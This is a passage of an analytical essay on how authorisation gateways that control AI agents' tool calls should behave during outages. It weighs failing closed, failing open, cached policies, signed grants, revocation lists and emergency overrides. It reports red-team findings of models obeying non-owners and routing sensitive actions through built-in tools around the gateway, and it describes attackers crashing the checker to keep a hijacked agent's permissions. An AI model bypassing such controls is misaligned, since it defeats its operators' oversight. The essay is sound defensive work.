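Faramesh is a design for an authorisation service, with a prototype, by Amjad Fatmi of Faramesh Labs. The service first converts the agent's request to a standard form, so that two differently worded requests to deploy the same program count as one action. It then decides from the action *A*, the policies *P* and the current state *S*, which includes budgets and approvals:

$$\mathcal{B}(A,P,S) \in \{\text{PERMIT}, \text{DEFER}, \text{DENY}\}$$

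$$\text{Exec}(A) \iff \mathcal{B}(A,P,S)=\text{PERMIT}$$

Under the second line, an action executes if and only if the decision is PERMIT. If a failure, a timeout or missing context prevents the service from evaluating the function, the effective decision is DENY or DEFER. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, such as a person approving it.

A crashed service can't return DENY, so another component has to enforce the refusal. In Faramesh, the service signs a permit for each action it allows. The permit contains a fingerprint of that exact action and can carry an expiry time. The component that runs the tool must reject any request without a valid permit. A crashed service signs no permits, so the tool doesn't run, even if a programmer forgot to handle error messages. Fatmi calls the permit check mandatory in one passage and optional in another, but the design depends on it to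 block actions during a crash.

The paper is inconsistent about the choice between DENY and DEFER. Its general rule allows either, but a later statement of the guarantees requires DENY. The choice matters because a deferred refund can go ahead once the service recovers, whereas the agent has to request a denied one again. But deferring could also leave thousands of actions to evaluate just as the service restarts.

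Faramesh also routes human approvals and emergency overrides through the same function. An approval changes *S*, and the service then evaluates the action again before releasing it. This keeps every decision in one place, but if a manager approved the refund during an outage, nothing would happen until the service came back.

Fatmi ran the prototype as a single process on one workstation. It denied or deferred all 200 actions in a test of timeouts and kill switches. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. The test also repeated only two kinds of fault, which is weaker evidence than testing 200 different faults would be. In other tests, the prototype blocked 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly and 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy.

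Fatmi defines *coverage* as the share of execution attempts in which no action ran without a valid permit. By his rule it should be exactly 1, but he measured 0.9993 in normal operation. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. It is unclear whether the program counted some blocked attempts as executions or whether about seven actions in 10,000 ran without permission. At 7,800 actions a minute, the latter would mean roughly five unauthorised actions a minute.

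Fatmi specifies the rest of the failure behaviour but reports no test of it. Under his specification, a service with several copies must refuse or defer when it loses its leader or when too few copies can agree, and a network break must never lead to implicit permission. A single process on one machine can't test either requirement. His list of bypass attempts also leaves out a flood of different requests, although his threat model includes flooding.

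### Five properties in *Before the Tool Call*

*Before the Tool Call* requires five properties of its authorisation function, which turns a tool call *T*, a passport *P* and policies Π into a decision *D* and a log entry *L*:

1. **Determinism.** The same (*T*, *P*, Π) always gives the same *D*.
2. **Completeness.** Every valid (*T*, *P*, Π) gives some *D*.
3. **Fail-closed.** If *P* is invalid, expired or suspended, or if Π is unavailable, then *D* = deny.
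4. **Non-bypassability.** *T* executes only if *D* = allow.
5. **Auditability.** Every (*T*, *P*, Π, *D*) produces a signed *L*.

The algorithm behind the function returns "allow" on its last line. It reaches that line only if the passport is active and includes the requested capability, a policy exists for that capability, and the agent's identity meets the policy's standard of verification. It then checks the policy's rules and denies the call if any of them matches.

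Those last rules are prohibitions, such as one that denies a refund above the limit. If an engineer forgets to write one, the call goes through, which is the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. So the design uses permissions to decide which tools an agent may use, but relies partly on prohibitions to decide how the agent may use them.

The paper sketches a proof that the algorithm has all five properties, given certain assumptions. Determinism and completeness follow from the code, because every path returns a decision and none uses a language model. Non-bypassability, however, depends on the agent's software calling the function before every tool call and waiting for the answer, which the paper states as an assumption. If the call to the function crashes and the agent's software carries on, the tool still runs.

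The design also requires denial when the whole service is unavailable, a rule separate from the algorithm. Operators may switch to failing open during development or migration, and the log is supposed to record this override. It isn't obvious how the log would record each unchecked call, since the function that signs the entries isn't running. The specification includes escalation to a human, but the reference software doesn't.

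The paper reports tests of the engine on 4,437 decisions in the contest and speed measurements over 1,000 requests in each mode. The online service took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, and 99% of its decisions took less than 77. At those speeds, a gateway that refuses after half a second without an answer would seldom refuse wrongly, although the figures exclude network time. The paper reports no test with the service switched off, so the only evidence for the third property is the algorithm and the 173 malformed requests.

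### Eleven reconstructed incidents

*aiAuthZ* reconstructs 11 cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email, chat and files, and could run commands. Seven of the cases are authorisation failures, such as an agent obeying someone who isn't its owner. Two involve runaway use of resources. The gateway isn't meant to prevent the remaining two.

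The paper tested each case on six models, so the seven authorisation cases gave 42 chances for a model to make the dangerous call. Models made it six times, and the gateway blocked all six.

Six attempts show very little, because a gateway that let through one dangerous call in three would still block six in a row about 9% of the time. The same person also reconstructed the cases and built the gateway. Since the policy forbade the calls and the gateway was working, the result was close to guaranteed. In discussing its larger test of 15 models, the paper itself says that a policy's refusal of a forbidden tool is no surprise. The six attempts do show that some models make calls that only an outside check will stop, but not what happens when that check fails.

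In the same paper's trials with two kinds of agent software, the agents' built-in tools for running commands, reading files and browsing the web were still on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. This matters for anyone who plans to fail closed, because an agent with a second route may take it during an outage. One remedy in the paper is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.

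Refusals can also block legitimate work when the authorisation service is working normally. In simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models in the test. The person who wanted to make the payment would at least have noticed that it had not gone through.

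### "Build a more reliable checker"

Critics object that refusing only turns a security problem into an availability problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives them some support, since it counts "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. By that standard, failing closed helps an attack succeed when someone floods the service until every agent stops.

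Defenders of refusal answer that the fault lies in the checker, so the company should make it more reliable and keep the rule. Authensor holds that a brief pause in agents' work is better than a period of unchecked execution, and it doesn't let customers change the setting. Cloudflare's login service, Access, refused people in the same way in June 2025, and Cloudflare later rebuilt the storage behind it. This answer seems reasonable for short outages with independent causes, because engineers know how to reduce those. It is weaker when a bad policy record reaches every copy of the checker at once, as Google's did, and Authensor's argument about a brief pause doesn't cover an outage of several hours.

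Extra copies of the service can also cause refusals. Fatmi requires every copy to apply the same version of a company's policy. If a network fault cuts one copy off from the rest, that copy can't check whether the policy has changed, so it has to refuse requests even though it is working properly.

Running the checker next to the agent also improves reliability, because a network fault can't separate them. Faramesh allows this, and *Before the Tool Call* measured a median of 174 milliseconds for a version that makes decisions locally. But *aiAuthZ* keeps its policy on a separate machine, on the grounds that an attacker who takes over the agent's software also takes over any permission system inside it. Moving the checker closer to the agent therefore protects it from outages but leaves it more exposed to attacks through the agent. A separate process on the agent's machine is a compromise,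 though it still fails if an attacker gains control of the whole machine.

Even Authensor makes an exception to strict refusal. Its software stores earlier decisions to allow an action and can apply them when it can't reach the authorisation service, so it refuses only actions without a stored permission. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of reusing earlier decisions in this way, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

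## The case for letting requests through when the check fails

The argument for refusing is strongest when the failed check decides whether the agent has permission. But a $500 refund may also go through other checks on its way to the payment system, such as a counter that limits each agent to 60 calls a minute or a filter that scans the customer's email for hidden instructions. If the counter breaks for an hour and the gateway lets calls through, the shop loses some protection against overload, but the agent's permissions stay the same. Refusing every call would stop refunds for that hour.

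People who favour failing open argue that a check which only meters or filters requests, like the counter, shouldn't be able to stop all of them.

### Google's promise

The main example is Google's response to the June 2025 outage, when a faulty quota check crashed Service Control. In the incident report that Ventrata reproduces, Google says, "We will modularize Service Control's architecture, so the functionality is isolated and fails open." Service Control should then still be able to serve requests if one check fails. Google also promises better testing, so its programs handle errors properly and fail open where necessary.

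Failing open was already the rule for quotas. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* tells services to accept all incoming requests when rate limiting is unavailable. Its stated reasons are that the limits exist to prevent overload and share capacity fairly, and that most customers stay below them. A server that requests quota and gets a 500, 503 or 504 error must ignore the error and continue. Google's *quota controller client*, a code library, contained much the same instruction in April 2024, more than a year before the outage.

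Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour and its rate limiter normally rejects 50 of them. If the limiter breaks and the service fails closed, it turns away 9,950 good requests an hour to stop 50 others. Even those 50 come from customers who are entitled to use the service but sent requests too quickly.

Google's Service Control also regularly returns a limited number of deliberate errors to quota requests, so that no service comes to depend on getting an answer. If a programmer has forgotten to make a service fail open, the mistake should show up during normal operation. Doing the same with permissions would be reckless, because each deliberate error would let a request through unchecked. As a rough test, a company probably shouldn't let a check fail open if it wouldn't dare to break that check on purpose for a few requests a day.

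Given all this, it is odd that a quota fault stopped so much of Google Cloud. The most likely explanation is that the same program handled quota and other checks. Google Cloud's *Checking Status* lists several things that Service Control verifies besides quota, including whether the customer's project is live, whether the customer has enabled the service and whether the API key is valid. When the program crashed, it stopped making those checks too, and a rule about ignoring quota errors couldn't replace them. If that explanation is right, "isolated" matters more than "fails open" in Google's promise, because a separate quota check can fail without stopping the API key check.

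The promise doesn't cover whether the key check should also fail open. Google Cloud's *Method* page on that call recommends keeping each result for 60 seconds and relying on it for much longer during errors, which is a form of failing stale rather than failing open. Under Google Cloud's more general advice, a server that can't reach Service Control can either ignore the error or return a 503. Servers should pass any 500 error on to their clients according to the same advice, but should ignore it according to the rate-limiting page. A programmer who applied the general advice to quotas would therefore create the dependency that Google's deliberate errors are meant to expose.

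### Permission, quantity and abuse

The argument for failing open is much stronger for some checks than for others, depending on whether they grant authority, limit quantity or detect abuse.

The argument for letting requests through mostly doesn't hold when the check grants authority. A gateway that lets the refund through without an answer gives the agent a power that nobody has confirmed it should have. The shop can permanently exempt harmless actions, such as looking up its opening hours, from the check. Engineers can see and test an exemption because it works the same way every day, whereas a fail-open setting takes effect only during a failure and covers whatever the agents request.

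The argument works well for quantity limits that protect capacity, but some quantity limits protect money instead. Suppose the shop's policy permits any refund under $1,000, and a separate counter caps each agent's refunds at $5,000 a day. If the counter fails open and a hijacked agent can make 60 calls a minute, it can pay out $30,000 a minute in $500 refunds, and the policy engine will approve every one. A budget like this is part of the permission, which is how *Faramesh* treats it.

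Failing open is also risky for limits that protect capacity. A flood of requests is quite likely to be the reason a rate limiter fails, and failing open then removes the limit during the flood. Google's reasoning about customers who stay below their limits applies to normal operations. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a crude limit, say 100 calls a minute per agent, that the gateway can enforce without an outside service.

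Abuse detection is the hardest of the three to judge. A filter that looks for bots or malicious instructions always misses some, so a company that uses one already tolerates some abuse. An hour without the filter may only let through more of the same kinds of abuse, provided that attackers don't notice and other defences still work. If the authorisation service is up, for example, an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email still can't do anything its policy forbids. But it can send a permitted $500 refund to the wrong person, and the filter may have been the only check that could catch that.

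### The price of Cloudflare's Turnstile switch

Cloudflare made this trade during the June 2025 outage. Its product Turnstile distinguishes people from bots on other companies' websites. A visitor's browser completes a challenge and receives a token, which the website asks Cloudflare to validate. Many of these checks failed or timed out because they depended on the storage that had gone down.

Hartman and Desai explain that Cloudflare had prepared kill switches for such an outage and used them to skip the failing calls so that visitors could get through. While the switches were on, Turnstile could accept the same valid token more than once. Hartman and Desai say an attacker might have used one genuine token to send many automated requests, but they don't report that anyone did.

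The switch kept most of the protection. Bots still failed the challenge and got no token, so an attacker would have needed a person, or some other way of passing, to get the first one. Turnstile could no longer enforce the rule that each token works only once. That rule presumably requires a shared record of used tokens, which would have been unavailable. Cloudflare could therefore give up only that part of the check, which was much better than letting everyone in.

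How good this trade-off is depends on what a token permits. If somebody uses a Turnstile token twice, a website gets an extra visit, perhaps from a spammer. If a shop relaxed the same rule for refund approvals, an agent could use one approval to pay a customer twice, which is a far worse result.

Cloudflare didn't apply this approach to Access and Gateway, which failed closed in the same outage. The switches also didn't solve every problem with Turnstile, since customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard with a password while Turnstile was unavailable. Hartman and Desai's timeline leaves out when staff turned the switches on, so it is hard to tell how long ordinary visitors were stuck before that.

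### The setting in real systems

In most gateways, one line of configuration sets whether the gateway refuses or allows a request when the check fails. The table gives the defaults in some widely used systems.

| Check | Setting | Default | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in Google's agent gateway | `failOpen` | `false` | Refuse |
| Authorisation in Envoy | `failure_mode_allow` | `false` | Refuse |
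| Rate limiting in Envoy | `failure_mode_deny` | `false` | Allow |
| Admission control in Kubernetes | `failurePolicy` | `Fail` | Refuse |

Google's agent gateway can call several services to check one request. The first checks the agent's identity, then the content goes through filters such as Model Armor, which checks for hidden instructions and sensitive data. Each service has its own `failOpen` value, so an operator could fail closed on identity and open on content. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for these connections lists the default as `false`, which means a failed call normally returns a generic 500 error to the client. With `true`, the request continues to the next check in the chain, so one failure doesn't cause the remaining checks to be skipped.

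Envoy is an open-source proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can hold a request while it consults another service. An older edition of Envoy's *External Authorization* explains that Envoy refuses requests when the authorisation service is unavailable unless an operator sets `failure_mode_allow` to true. By contrast, code documentation on pkg.go.dev for an older version of Envoy's interface shows that the rate-limiting filter blocks traffic during a failure only if someone sets `failure_mode_deny` to true. Envoy's developers seem to have made the same distinction as Google between permission and quantity. The settings are easy to misread, though, because `false` means "refuse" in one filter and "allow" in the other.

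Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, can ask outside services to approve a change before it takes effect. If a service doesn't answer, the `Fail` setting rejects the change and the `Ignore` setting accepts it. An earlier test version of this interface defaulted to `Ignore`.

The timeout matters almost as much as the failure setting, because it determines what counts as a failure. If a gateway fails open after one second, it will let a request through when the refusal takes 1.1 seconds to arrive. Google requires operators to choose a timeout between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and its samples use one second. Envoy's default for authorisation is 200 milliseconds, and agentgateway's *external authz* page gives two seconds for services called over ordinary web requests.

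CNOE (2026), an open-source community that builds tools for running software platforms, found that a 200-millisecond limit on authorisation checks was too short for its agent platform. When an agent listed its tools, it contacted all the tool servers at once, and some checks took longer than the limit. The platform then reported healthy servers as unavailable, even to users with the right permissions. CNOE raised the default timeout to 10 seconds, which fixes the false alarms while the gateway still refuses unauthorised calls. An operator might be tempted to make the gateway fail open instead. With the longer timeout, an agent may wait 10 seconds for each refusal when the authorisation service is down.

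### Settings that outlive the trial

Defenders of refusal reply that someone may fail open for a trial and then forget to change it back. Google's documentation shows how easily this could happen. In July 2026, every sample in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* had `failOpen: true`, including the samples for checking an agent's identity, and the page told readers to use the sample values. Anyone who copied a sample got a gateway that failed open, even though the official default, which applied if the line was left out, was to fail closed. Google Cloud had changed every sample to `false` by early September, and they are still `false` in the current version.

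A team that set up its gateway from the July page might begin with the sample for a dry run, Google's equivalent of AWS's log-only mode. When the team is ready, it deletes the `DRY_RUN` line, as the page instructs, and checks that the gateway now blocks a $2,000 refund. The test passes, but `failOpen: true` is still in the file, where it has no effect until the authorisation service fails. Google's later correction to the page doesn't change a file the team has already copied. A gateway could come to fail open by accident this way, though this example isn't evidence that any company's gateway did.

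The other part of the reply is that people don't complain about access granted by mistake. *RBAC Fails closed if service related to envoyExtAuthHttp is deleted*, an operator's question on the forum of Istio, which manages traffic between services, is a useful test. The operator explains that an outside service handles logins for part of a system. If someone accidentally deletes that service or misspells its name in a policy, Istio blocks all incoming traffic with the message "RBAC: access denied". The operator asks for a way to fail open, so that a small mistake doesn't take everything offline.

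A deleted service doesn't recover by itself, so if Istio failed open, the protected pages would keep loading without a login until someone noticed, which might take weeks. People who argue for failing open usually assume that engineers are already trying to end the outage. Here they might not be, because nothing would look broken. The person who answered on the forum held that access control should always fail closed, and suggested narrowing the rule so that chosen actions don't need the outside service. That would keep the less sensitive pages online after a mistake and keep the login check for the rest.

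Monitoring can make up for some of the missing complaints. Envoy keeps a counter called `failure_mode_allowed`, which goes up each time the proxy lets a request through because the authorisation call failed. An alert on that counter would reveal the deleted service within minutes, but someone has to set it up, and a team that has forgotten its fail-open setting may well have forgotten the alert too. The counter also gives only a total, so to find out which requests the policy would have refused, the shop has to log every request let through this way and run them all through the authorisation service once it works again. The shop may then be able to recover a wrong refund, but it can't undo an email that sent customer records to a stranger.

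## The case for deciding from the last valid policy

Failing closed and failing open both ignore the agent's permissions, even though that information still exists in most outages. The shop's refund rule will very probably be the same an hour after the authorisation service crashes as it was a minute before. A gateway with a copy of the rule can keep paying $500 refunds and refusing $2,000 ones. People who favour *failing stale* therefore think the choice between open and closed should seldom arise, because it matters only when the gateway has no usable copy.

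The argument depends on permissions changing much less often than programs check them. Some of the best figures come from Zanzibar, the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) reports peaks of about 4.2 million checks and 25,000 writes a second, or roughly 170 checks for every change. The ratio could be higher or lower for agents, since they make more calls than people do but may also need new permissions for each task.

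### Four ways to keep an answer available

With a *local copy of the policy*, the authorisation service publishes its rules in a signed file. A small policy engine beside each gateway downloads the file, checks the signature and saves the rules to disk. When an agent requests a refund, the engine evaluates the saved rules locally. If the service goes down, the engine misses updates but can still decide any request, including one for a customer or amount it has never handled. This approach works poorly for rules that depend on facts that change quickly. For example, the engine can't enforce a cap on refunds of $5,000 a day using a copy of yesterday's total, because it needs the current running total.

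With *cached decisions*, the gateway saves answers instead of rules. After the service allows agent 12 to refund $500 to a particular customer, the gateway stores that answer with an expiry time and reuses it if the same request comes in before then. This needs no policy engine at the gateway, but in an outage it helps only with repeated requests, and a repeated refund may well be a mistake. A programmer can get more matches by storing the answer under a broader label, such as "agent 12, refund", but then the gateway may allow a $2,000 refund because the service allowed a $500 one.

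With *signed grants*, the agent holds the saved answer. At the start of a task, the authorisation service signs a statement such as "agent 12 may refund up to $500 per order until 3 p.m.", and the agent attaches it to every call. The gateway verifies the signature with a public key it already holds, then checks the expiry time and the call against the grant's terms. Because each grant expires, a gateway that loses contact for a week doesn't keep honouring last week's permissions.

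The last option is a *backup service* that replays recent sessions. While the main service works, the backup records the main service's successful answers. When the main service fails, requests go to the backup, which gives the same answer to any caller with a matching record. Unlike an extra copy of the main service, the backup can run different code on different systems, so a bad record that crashes one might not crash the other.

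### Zanzibar and the age of a permission

Zanzibar keeps copies of its permission data in more than 30 locations and answers most checks from a nearby copy, which may be several seconds old. An old copy can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something confidential. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy from before his removal, he can read the new text.

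Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a *zookie*, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves his changes, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest data and returns a zookie to the application. The application stores the zookie with the new text and includes it in every later check on that text. For those checks, Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie. Bob was removed before Charlie saved, so every such copy includes the removal. Bob may still be able to read the old version for a few seconds, but this does little harm because he could have read it before.

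About 99% of checks carry a zookie more than ten seconds old, and Zanzibar can usually answer them from a nearby copy of the data. Its servers can also keep working when they lose access to their configuration database, because they all use a version that every server has already loaded. Pang and colleagues report availability above 99.999% over three years. They measured it by replaying a sample of real requests, allowing five seconds for an ordinary request and 15 seconds for one that needed very recent data.

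Zanzibar is better evidence for working from slightly old data than for surviving a long outage, since its copies are normally seconds behind, not hours. It also checks some requests, such as Charlie's edit, against the latest permissions, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are slower and less available. A refund resembles Charlie's edit more than Bob's reading. A company that followed Google's example closely would let agents look up orders using a stale copy of the permissions, but would want a check against the latest ones before they paid anyone.

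Applications that use Zanzibar still have to fail closed, refusing access when they have no explicit authorisation. Pang and colleagues give this as one reason for making Zanzibar so reliable.

### Microsoft's backup for logins

Microsoft Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, handles logins for companies that use Microsoft's cloud. It has a backup service that replays past responses, and Dadzie (2026) describes this service as still part of the system. Abdo's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* explains how it works. After each successful login, the backup stores a record for that combination of user, device, application and resource, and keeps it for up to three days. If a login later fails unexpectedly, Entra's gateway sends the request to the backup. The backup checks the session cookie or renewal token that came with the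 request, looks for an exact match among its records, and returns the response the main service would have given. When the main service recovers, traffic moves back.

Abdo says that 93% of requests are for access that Microsoft granted recently. This figure describes normal traffic, so it only estimates what the backup could handle in an outage. Coverage also depends on how an application logs users in. According to Microsoft's *Backup authentication system*, the backup doesn't support several common login methods or guests from other organisations.

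The backup rechecks some conditions, including the user's network address and type of device. It can't look up others, such as whether the user still has an administrator's role, so by default it assumes these haven't changed since the last login. An administrator can switch this assumption off for any policy, but users under that policy then lose the backup. Administrators have to choose the right setting before an outage begins.

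If someone disables an account, revokes a session or detects a serious risk just before the outage, Microsoft's backup blocks the affected user until the main service returns. However, the backup can't check for newly revoked certificates, so an administrator who needs to act quickly must revoke the session itself.

Whether an agent is covered depends on the kind of identity it uses. The backup system protects *managed identities*, which Azure creates and maintains for software that runs there. It doesn't protect software registered as an ordinary *service principal*, even if that software runs on Azure. A company's staff could therefore keep working through an outage while its agents stopped. Even a protected agent gets only a login from the backup, so another component still has to decide whether $500 is too much.

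### How long a grant should last

Suppose that a grant lasts for a time *T* and that agents renew at half-life, so a five-hour grant gives way to a new one after two and a half hours. At any moment, each agent holds a grant with between *T*/2 and *T* left to run. An agent that was just about to renew when the outage began has *T*/2. Every agent can therefore work through an outage of length *L* if

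$$\frac{T}{2} \ge L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T \ge 2L$$

To cover a 148-minute outage like Cloudflare's in June 2025, *T* has to be at least 296 minutes. A five-hour grant lasts at least 150 minutes into the outage, two minutes longer than needed. With a one-hour grant, the first agents stop after 30 minutes and the last after 60, so all of them are idle for at least 88 minutes.

The drawback of a long grant is a long revocation delay. If a manager withdraws an agent's permission just after the agent has renewed its grant, that grant still works for nearly the whole of *T*. The table shows both effects, along with the number of calls one agent could make before its grant ran out.

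| Grant lifetime | Time left for every agent when an outage begins | After 148 minutes | Longest revocation delay | Calls in that time, at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | All stopped | 5 minutes | 300 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | All stopped | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| 5 hours | 2.5 hours | All working | 5 hours | 18,000 |

If a hijacked agent makes one call a second, each call pays a $500 refund and nothing else limits the total, the agent can pay out $1.8 million in an hour and $9 million in five. A person with a withdrawn permission could also do some harm in five hours, but could not issue 18,000 refunds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures this exposure by multiplying an agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential. By that measure, a 60-second delay, which hardly matters for a person, allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls by an agent that makes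 100 a second.

Parakhin proposes limiting credentials by number of operations instead of time. If an agent has to check in after every *n* operations, it can perform at most *n* unauthorised ones, however fast it works. The shop could combine the two limits. Suppose its support agent normally pays eight refunds an hour, or about 20 during the 148-minute outage. If each grant covers 40 refunds or five hours, and the agent renews it after using half of either allowance, the agent will have at least 20 refunds and two and a half hours left when the outage starts. That is enough to keep working until the service returns. If someone hijacks the agent, it can pay out at most 40 refunds, or $20,000, after the withdrawal.

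But some component has to count the refunds. If the shop runs ten gateways and each keeps its own count, a hijacked agent can issue its full 40 refunds through each one and pay out $200,000 in total. A shared counter prevents this, but it is another service that can fail.

Lifetimes can also vary with the action. An agent might hold a five-hour grant for looking up orders and a five-minute one for paying refunds. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) also gives five minutes as an example of a short lifetime, but it favours having validators check online for revoked tokens, on the grounds that networks are nearly always available. That is reasonable for everyday use, but it gives up the main advantage of a grant during an outage.

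### When the newest policy is the fault

Keeping the last policy doesn't help if that policy caused the failure. This happened to Cloudflare on November 18, 2025, when an oversized file for its bot detector crashed the software that handles traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in a database's permissions, which made the database write multiple entries to the file and doubled its size. The file then went to every machine on the network, according to a passage of Cloudflare's post-mortem quoted by Willison (2025). Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts the disruption at about two hours and ten minutes. It also describes a second outage on December 5, which affected 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes.

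The network had been running on a good version of the file until the new one arrived. In a review completed by May 2026, Cloudflare drew a general rule from this, that its systems should use the last known good configuration where possible and fail open or closed only where it isn't. Engineers have chosen between failing open and failing closed case by case, according to whether a reduced service is better than none. If the bot detector received an unreadable file today, it should reject the file and keep the old one. If it had no old one, it would let traffic through unfiltered. A permission check could follow the same order, but if it had no earlier policy to use, refusing the request would be more sensible.

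The rule works only if the program tests the new file before it discards the old one. Cloudflare found that both outages involved code written as if its input would always be valid. In November the crash came from `.unwrap()`, an instruction in the Rust programming language that crashes the program if an operation returns an error. Cloudflare now bans it outside tests and build scripts. A gateway that receives a new permission policy could check its signature and size, load it alongside the old one, and run a few requests with known answers, such as the $500 refund and the $2,000 one. Google's Service Control loaded the same bad policy after every restart, so the gateway should also keep the old policy on disk to avoid doing the same.

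Tests like these catch a broken policy but may miss a well-formed one that is wrong. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone to release configuration the way it already released software. Snapstone sends a packaged change to part of the network, monitors the effect and automatically reverses the change if something breaks. For Workers, its service for running customers' code, Cloudflare updates free customers first and the most critical groups more slowly. The company expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

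Policy changes need gradual release as much as code changes do, because programs act on both and a mistake in either can stop every machine that loads it. Google released its quota check gradually, but this didn't prevent the June 2025 outage because the bad policy record went everywhere at once.

Health monitoring catches a policy that wrongly denies requests much more easily than one that wrongly allows them. If a new policy blocks all refunds, the error rate jumps and the release stops. If a new policy accidentally raises the refund limit from $1,000 to $100,000, the error rate may even fall. To catch that mistake, the shop could run recent requests through the old and new policies and have a person review every request that changes from "deny" to "allow".

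Reverting to an earlier policy can also restore a permission that somebody meant to remove. Suppose a new policy withdraws agent 12's access but also contains a typo that blocks half the shop's refunds. When the system goes back to yesterday's version, agent 12 regains access. Urgent withdrawals therefore need to be stored outside the policy file, where a reversal can't undo them.

### A recent copy can still be wrong

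Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, raises an objection that applies to every version of failing stale. Setting a maximum age for the gateway's saved copy limits how long the gateway can enforce outdated permissions, but can't by itself guarantee that it enforces current ones. If the limit is 60 seconds and a manager withdraws a permission one second after the gateway's last update, the gateway can follow its instructions and still allow the action for another 59 seconds.

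Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and calls the number an *epoch*. Suppose the authorisation service approves a share purchase under epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. If the agent's trading limit then falls, the epoch becomes 42, and the enforcement point rejects the old order. If the enforcement point can't confirm the current epoch within the permitted age, Shajari's design refuses the action or sends it for a complete new authorisation online. New authorisation is impossible while the authorisation service is down, so the design then fails closed for important actions.

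Even an up-to-date check leaves a gap, because the permission may change between the check and the payment. To close it, the payment system must compare the number and make the payment in a single step, which many outside providers don't support. Shajari tested whether outdated orders were rejected only in a trading prototype, with a simulated broker and a gateway on the same system, and did not test the stronger guarantees. The objection follows from what a cache is, so it doesn't depend on those tests.

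How much the gap matters depends on why the permission changed. If an employee moves to another team and her agent can read the old team's orders for another hour, the shop loses very little. If the shop learns at 10:05 that someone has hijacked agent 12, every call it makes from then on could be an attack. Suppose agent 12 renewed a five-hour grant at 10:00 and the authorisation service crashes at 10:10. An old policy still works well for the shop's other agents, but agent 12 can keep paying refunds until 3 p.m.

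This combination may be more common than chance would suggest, because an attacker who expects to lose access can keep it by crashing the authorisation service or cutting the gateway off from updates. An outsider with no existing permissions has much less to gain from an outage if the system fails stale than if it fails open, but an attacker who already controls an agent can keep using that agent's old permissions.

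### What a revocation list can repair

The usual answer is to send withdrawals by a separate route. The shop publishes a short signed list of grants and agents to refuse, on servers that don't depend on the authorisation service, and every gateway downloads it once a minute. When a call arrives with a valid grant, the gateway also checks the list. Agent 12 would then stop at about 10:06 instead of 3 p.m., even with the authorisation service down, and the other agents could keep their five-hour grants.

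Every part of the separate route has to be independent of the authorisation service. If the staff who add names to the list log in through that service, or the list sits in the same storage as the policies, the route fails in the same outage. Microsoft's backup does something similar for logins by blocking users whose access an administrator has just revoked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for services to send each other notice of such events almost immediately.

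A gateway also has to know when it has missed an update. *Vouchsafe* (2026), which describes tokens that a program can verify offline, states that its decisions are correct relative to the tokens and revocations a verifier has received, and that the surrounding system has to deliver the revocations or limit the tokens' lifetimes. If an attacker blocks the download, an old revocation list without agent 12 on it still looks valid. The shop can put a time on each list so that the gateway notices when the latest one is ten minutes old, but someone still has to decide whether the gateway then fails open or closed. That choice now arises only when two independent systems have failed. The shop might refuse refunds at that point and continue to allow order lookups.

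Delegation also makes revocation harder. If agent 12 has passed part of its authority to three other agents, refusing agent 12 doesn't stop them unless their grants name the original grant and the gateway checks for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". A list also doesn't stop queued work that has already passed the gateway. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses both problems. Shajari summarises its design as cutting off authority at its source, putting barriers where actions take effect and accounting for every channel that may still hold old work. The withdrawal has to reach each barrier, so a network failure could delay this too.

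Finally, a revocation list can only take permissions away. If the shop wants to lower agent 12's limit from $500 to $200 during the outage, it can revoke the old grant but can't issue a new one. Similarly, the other mechanisms only preserve permissions that existed before the outage, but the engineer who has to restore yesterday's policy may need a permission she has never had.

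## The case for an emergency override within deny-by-default

An engineer who has to restore yesterday's policy needs a permission that the shop doesn't normally give her. If the authorisation service is down and the gateway fails closed, nobody can add that permission during the outage. People who favour an emergency override think the shop should write the permission into the rules beforehand, specify when it applies, and keep refusing everything else.

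A deny-by-default policy can include an emergency override. Under deny by default, the service refuses only what the policy doesn't expressly permit. A permission that applies only in an emergency is still an express permission, just as a rule that allows refunds only on weekdays is.

### The override rule

The rule allows a request if the normal policy permits it or if five other conditions all hold:

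$$\text{allow} \iff N \lor (E \land P \land S \land T \land D)$$

*N* is true when the normal policy permits the request. *E* means that someone entitled to declare an emergency has done so, *P* that the requester is an eligible person, *S* that the action falls within the emergency scope, *T* that the time limit hasn't passed, and *D* that the requester has met the attached duties, such as giving a reason. If any of these five is false, the decision depends on *N* alone.

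Suppose the shop's emergency scope contains only two actions, restarting the authorisation service and restoring one of the last three signed policies. Only the on-call engineers are eligible, and an emergency lasts an hour unless someone declares another. The normal policy permits none of the requests below.

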